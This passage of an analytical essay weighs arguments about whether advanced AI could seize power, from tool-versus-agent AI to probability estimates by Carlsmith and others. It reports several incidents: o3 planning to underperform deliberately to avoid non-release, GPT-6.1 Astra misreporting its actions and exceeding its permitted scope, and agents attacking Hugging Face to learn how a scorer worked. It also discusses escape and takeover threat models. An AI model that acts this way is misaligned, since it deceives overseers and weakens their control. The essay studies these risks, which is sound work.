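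Karnofsky describes such a "tool" as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An "agent" performs the same calculation but then carries out the action. He argues that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they can choose to have the program display the result instead of acting on it. If the tool would benefit from more data, it can list the data that would help, and people can decide whether to provide it.

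Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

Developers might therefore tell the AI to prefer plans that people can understand and predict. But the AI would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient understands this prediction, despairs and dies, so the prediction proves accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

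Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI could outdo human planners just by running a human-like method of prediction faster. Researchers needed about 30 years, and programs they wrote themselves, to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky argues that an instruction to only make suggestions is written in English and still has to be specified precisely, and he expects any specification to have hidden problems.

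These are good reasons to distrust a tool's advice, but they don't show that a tool would gather resources or resist being unplugged. People would have to carry out every harmful step, and they would probably notice if a plan for a mouse brain required them to seize a power station. They would be less likely to notice a flaw among billions of connections. In a mouse brain, such a flaw would at worst produce an abnormal mouse, but it would matter far more if the company asked the tool to design a better AI and then ran the result without understanding it.

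The proposal's bigger weakness is that companies may not want tools. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default because most software he knew worked that way. Yudkowsky answered that people mainly notice the software that requires their input. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to approve each order.

Later events partly support both of them. Early chatbots could discuss almost any subject but did very little unless asked, which showed that an AI can have broad ability without constantly pursuing goals of its own. Companies then gave similar models software tools and used them as agents, because an assistant that finishes a job is worth more than one that describes how to do it.

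Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes another alternative to a single powerful agent. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. A commenter named Eli calls Drexler's work a newer version of something like tool AI. To design a mouse brain, one service might trace neurons, another might predict their activity, and a third might check the other two for errors. Together they could outperform any human laboratory, though none of them would have the completed mouse as its goal.

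Drexler's proposal shows that superhuman ability doesn't require one agent with one long-term goal. It also gives people more places to check the work. But somebody has to decide what each service does next and combine the results. If the company automates that job, the coordinating system has to plan the entire project, and the worry about plans applies to that system. The services would also have to stay separate, which OpenAI's agents did not do before the Hugging Face attack.

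### Whether learning from people helps

The strongest objection to the argument from plans is that nobody makes AI by picking plans at random. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then correct them when they behave badly. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* adds that training favours simple solutions over random ones. All of this should make a model's plans much more like a person's than random plans are.

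Bensinger concedes that a random plan doesn't approximate a trained model particularly well, but he thinks it is closer in the ways that matter than a civilization of brilliant human scientists would be. Imitating people doesn't require being like them inside, just as a program can predict the weather without being a cloud. He attributes human kindness to complicated machinery in the brain, which training on text might not reproduce.

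Bostrom allowed that an AI made by copying a person's brain might inherit that person's goals, but a language model copies only what people wrote. A model trained on a diary, the emulation report's example, could sound like the writer without sharing the writer's motives.

Correction is also limited because developers can reward a model only for behaviour they can observe, in situations they can create. Bensinger notes that they can't train an AI not to kill people by showing it real examples of itself doing so. They have to use substitutes and hope that the training carries over to real situations. A model that designs brains would be doing something no person has done, so its training would contain little that resembled its hardest decisions.

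The lesson may still carry over. Models do apply human norms to new situations, and some of OpenAI's agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack on Hugging Face. A process that produced plans at random would not do that. Bensinger's argument is a reason to doubt that such norms will hold under pressure, but the comparison to a random plan greatly exaggerates how alien present models are.

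A more modest hope is that an AI would care about people just enough to leave them alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. This would follow if a model's concern for people were always a shallow imitation. The conclusion is much less clear if training can produce real but imperfect concern, as upbringing does in people.

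Learning from people could also make such a system more likely to act against them, since people seek power too and have written many stories about machines that fight to stay switched on.

### Covert behaviour in tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for deception, published a study of "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 came across a written statement that its developers would not release a model that did too well in chemistry. In its written reasoning, o3 mentioned wanting to survive and planned to get some answers wrong on purpose.

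This looks very much like the chess robot protecting its plug. Like the robot, o3 may have protected itself only to finish its task, or it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about AI. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling a model that another system will finish its task equally well. If the model protects itself only to finish the task, it should then stop protecting itself.

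The researchers also trained o3 to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models more often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

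The study shows that models can deceive people to achieve a goal, and that training can make this deception much less common in tests. It doesn't show that any model has a lasting goal of its own. The researchers designed the situations to create a conflict, and a model that deceives in one of them might have no goal in the next.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to addressing lasting goals. The company claims that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, though it accepts that the model misbehaves in some contexts. The word "coherent" matters because the seventh premise requires an AI that pursues the same unintended goal from one situation to the next. Anthropic also argues that the model could not have undermined the tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks, but that reason gets weaker as models become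 more capable.

The company publishes its later ratings in system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's assessment of the overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, again rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

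The ratings are a judgement of how dangerous a model is overall, so a higher rating needn't mean that its goals are worse. The same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. thezvi thinks this is happening, with alignment methods improving but capabilities improving faster.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* gives several reasons to think some of Anthropic's conclusions are too confident. Checking a model's written reasoning can't reveal reasoning it never writes down. Anthropic may also underestimate how often the model recognizes a test. Many of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. The post doesn't claim Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Its criticisms matter most for the kind of AI the bootstrapping argument describes, one that has an unintended goal and knows when to hide it.

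### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in September because the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without asking for further instructions.

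Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

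This trade-off is the best recent evidence for Bensinger's version of the argument. To an agent that has learnt to finish its task, a broken program and a missing permission are both obstacles. Rewarding it for persisting when a program breaks may also encourage it to get around missing permissions, unless training teaches it to treat the two differently. METR's outside investigators found something similar in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how a scorer worked, and neither case required the AI to have a secret plan of its own.

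There is much weaker evidence that such a system would kill anyone to finish a mouse brain, or that it would have any goals once the task was over. An agent overstepping its permission to finish a coding task doesn't show either of these things. The news reports also don't give the rate at which GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short of its intended behavior.

The cancellation does show that a developer can find such behaviour before release and drop a product because of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. If a later version does well in the tests, OpenAI will still have to establish that it behaves the same way when it doesn't recognize that it is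 being tested.

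## How likely the whole chain is

Someone could find each of the seven premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because several of them have to be true together. This is the objection, recorded by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, that a single failed condition would prevent the disaster. Suppose an argument has five necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, and that learning about one step tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is:

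0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Five steps that each look likely therefore give a conclusion that is probably false. At 50% per step, the result is about 3%.

### Several routes to the same end

Proponents reply that an AI blocked on one route can take another. If three independent routes to a disaster each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

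Philosophers call an argument conjunctive if all its steps have to hold, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. The bootstrapping argument is partly both, since the AI could gain power by any of several routes but would need the motive in every case.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the AI is general, an 80% chance that it gets access to the world, a 66% chance that at least one route to power works, and a 20% chance that it has a reason to act against people. Multiplying these gives about 9.5%. More routes to power could raise the result, but never above 20%, because the AI would need a motive to take any of them. If the chance of a motive were 80%, the result would be about 38%.

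### When the steps depend on each other

These calculations assume independence, which is rarely realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI turns out to be very capable or only moderately capable. A very capable AI passes each of five steps with 90% probability, and a moderately capable one with 10%. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of passing all five is now:

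0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

This is about ten times the 3% that comes from assuming independence. But correlation between alternative routes lowers the chance that at least one of them works, because whatever blocks one tends to block the others.

| Case | Independent | Partly correlated | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps at 80% | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| Five necessary steps at 50% | 3% | 30% | 50% |
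| Three alternative routes at 30% | 66% | 53% | 30% |

The middle column uses the same even split between two kinds of AI. The chances per step are 95% and 65% in the top row and 90% and 10% in the next row. The chances per route are 55% and 5%.

The steps in this argument are correlated. An AI that could do original science in many fields would probably also be good at AI research, molecular design and finding flaws in software, so a single very capable system could make several steps true at once. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would therefore underestimate how likely the conclusion is.

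But the correlation is far from perfect. For example, agents are already better at defeating computer security than at open-ended research. Robots and power stations take time to build however clever the AI is, and greater ability does not by itself give an AI worse goals. Some steps may even make others less likely. If an AI escapes early and clumsily, people are more likely to improve containment before a stronger one tries.

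### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse long chains of steps to make something look unlikely, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, all of which Trump survived.

In a passage quoted by jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

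- People multiply the chance of each stage as it looks today. They should ask how likely a stage is if all the earlier ones have already happened. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it would.
- People treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.
- People avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. This gives a skeptic a reason to keep adding stages.

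The last two mistakes are easy to make with the seven-premise version of the bootstrapping argument. Someone who gave every premise 80% would get 21% for the whole chain. Removing self-improvement and molecular machines, which the conclusion doesn't strictly need, raises this to 33%. A skeptic could then split each of the remaining five premises in two, give each half 80%, and get 11% without having learnt anything new.

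Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's calculation of the chance that cryonics would work, so that someone frozen after death could later be revived. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is hard to imagine vividly enough that the earlier steps have succeeded, and that his first version had included too many "other" ways to fail. But he defended the method because businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step of a purchase, and get better estimates than they would by guessing the total.

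jefftk is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is sound mathematics. The fallacy lies in choosing the wrong stages or the wrong numbers, so a critic has to say which stage is unnecessary or which number is too low. Simply naming the fallacy doesn't refute an estimate.

### Counting the same route twice

Proponents can make the opposite mistake. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes and then adds them up can make almost anything look likely. Adding is correct only if no two routes could both succeed. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, but someone estimates 10% for each and adds the estimates to get 100%. The true chance that at least one works is about 40%. The post says people rarely do this sum explicitly, and more often call an argument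 disjunctive and leave the listener to overestimate its probability.

The four routes in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* shouldn't count as four independent chances. Two of them are building molecular systems with permission and building them without it, and both fail if molecular machines turn out to be impossible. Manipulating people also overlaps with building molecular systems with permission, because the AI might get the permission by manipulation.

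### Survival as the long chain

Nate Soares turns the skeptic's objection around. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argues that it is survival that requires many things to go right. He sorts them into three groups:

- The world has to allow a safe use of advanced AI, and a leading organization has to know of one and have enough time to carry it out.
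- Researchers have to see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an advanced AI to study.
- The organization that gets there first has to care about safety, tell real solutions from false ones, notice warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

Soares puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% within our lifetimes.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes Jack Rabuck, who noticed the same reversal while listening to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Patel thought of human extinction as a chain that would fail if any link broke, while Yudkowsky thought of human survival that way and expected most paths to end in extinction. This would explain why Yudkowsky could be confident about the outcome without being able to predict the steps.

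Soares's list is open to the same criticism as the skeptic's. If three conditions for survival each had a 40% chance and were independent, the chance of survival would be only 6%. He accepts that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people are, and that some can make up for others. For example, a very good technical solution would make coordination between companies less important. He says the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence, however many problems he listed. He is pessimistic about it largely because of how governments handled COVID-19.

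The two ways of counting can be checked against each other, because either catastrophe or survival has to happen and their probabilities should add up to 100%. Suppose someone lists five conditions for catastrophe at 50% each and gets 3%, then lists four conditions for survival at 50% each and gets 6%. The missing 91% consists of futures that fit neither list, so some of the conditions are unnecessary or the probabilities assigned to them are too low.

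Soares's model also takes for granted, as titotal objects in the comments, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. That assumption covers most of the argument about molecular machines, escape and independence. Bensinger replies with his points about mental arithmetic and Go, but neither shows that an AI could build chip factories or keep a power grid running. Another commenter says that the model ignores the possibility that warnings will lead to a huge safety effort, or that AI will develop slowly. Soares does discuss warnings, but only to say that hoping they will wake people up is wishful thinking.

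### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of each step. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

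Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, as Yudkowsky's first point requires.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
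| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is unsure about the third premise because developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and they can control some of those. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still recover from damage that large. His 5% is an estimate of "existential catastrophe", an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be but doesn't have to kill everyone.

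He treats the figure as very rough. With low and high values for each premise, the result runs from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regards the figure as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for that. To check whether the number of steps had biased him, he compressed the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version.

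In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

A reader in 2026 who thinks today's agents already establish the first two premises can set both to 100%, and Carlsmith's other four numbers then give about 10%. But Carlsmith chose those four assuming that people might have until 2070 to learn how to make such systems safe. If the systems arrive decades earlier, the later premises may be more likely too.

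The Hugging Face attack also resembles what Carlsmith calls a warning shot, in which a fairly weak AI breaks out of containment, takes resources without permission or tampers with how people score it. He expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar disaster, which is part of the reason he put the fourth premise no higher than 65%. OpenAI's new monitoring rules are the kind of correction he hoped for. But he also warns against relying on such corrections, because a developer may fix the behaviour without fixing the goal behind it, more capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, and less cautious companies may carry on regardless.

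### A fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, so their conditional probabilities are multiplied. An OR gate means any one of them is enough. One tree can thus show both necessary steps and alternative routes.

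At the top, six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- people create a "seed AI" that can start the process
- containment fails
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones

Lower in the chain, a seed AI could take different forms. It might have general intelligence, be worse than people at most things but exceptionally good at AI research, or be a whole-brain emulation.

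Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they think serious estimates would take much more research. Their tree is still useful because it shows how much the risk depends on the choice of gate. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, such as giving it safe goals and keeping those goals the same. Nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four do, and the chance of that is 6%. If all four are necessary, the chance of failure is 94%.

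The paper's description of containment is similarly ambiguous. It first says that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but then restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent and also getting past the barriers. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second. The second reading fits the scenario better, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent can't escape as a superintelligence.

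### What the two models leave out

Neither model was designed for the bootstrapping argument, so each matches its premises only loosely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares Carlsmith's premises with its own claims in a similar way and cautions that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

| Premise of the bootstrapping argument | Carlsmith | Barrett and Baum |
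|---|---|---|
| 1. General intelligence | Partly: superhuman ability at some powerful tasks is enough | Optional: one of several kinds of seed AI |
| 2. Designing brains | Left out | Left out, though copying a brain is one route |
| 3. Self-improvement | Not required | Required |
| 4. Molecular machines | Left out as a step; new technology is one possible source of power | Left out |
| 5. Escape from containment | No separate step: people put the system to use | Required |
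| 6. Doing without people | No separate step: part of permanent loss of power | No separate step: part of gaining complete dominance |
| 7. Reason to act against people | Third and fourth premises | The three conditions about goals and deterrence |

Neither model requires an AI that can design a mouse brain, and neither includes a step for molecular machines. Carlsmith's 5% or 10% therefore covers more than the cases where all seven premises are true, including ones in which AI gains power gradually through ordinary business. The full chain has to be less likely than this broader set of events. The shorter argument, which leaves out self-improvement and molecular machines, is much closer to what Carlsmith estimated.

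### What people's estimates measure

Published estimates differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher | 2019 | AI does not go well "by default" | about 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | about 5% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | The same | over 10% |
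| So8res | 2022 | Ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes | over 90% |

Shah's figure comes from an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, in which he gave a 90% chance of things going well. Three people are too few to represent the field, and they all gave their numbers before the evidence of 2026. They also chose to work on AI risk. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about it are heavily selected for being worried, and that this probably distorts his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. A survey would be more informative if it recruited AI researchers whether or not they worried about risk, asked about one outcome by one date, and published the full range of answers as well as the median.

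An expert who thinks the bootstrapping argument is weak may still give a high estimate of extinction from AI, because the argument mainly concerns killing that the AI itself intends, while the estimate may include other ways AI could lead to extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people, and divides them by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. The paper presents these as possibilities to prevent, not as forecasts. People have to avoid all five to survive, so even a 90% chance of avoiding each one would leave a 41% chance of disaster if the five were independent.

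*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) objects to multiplying one universal list of factors because this hides differences between the ways a disaster could happen. It splits the risk of a permanent existential outcome into two parts, depending on whether the outcome involves a specified civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a catastrophe and a 25% chance that it would lead to extinction or some other permanent loss, which contributes 5% to the total. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without such a catastrophe, perhaps by gradually handing over decisions, the total is 8%. One expert could then say 20% and another 8% without disagreeing, because one was asked about a catastrophe and the other about a permanent loss.
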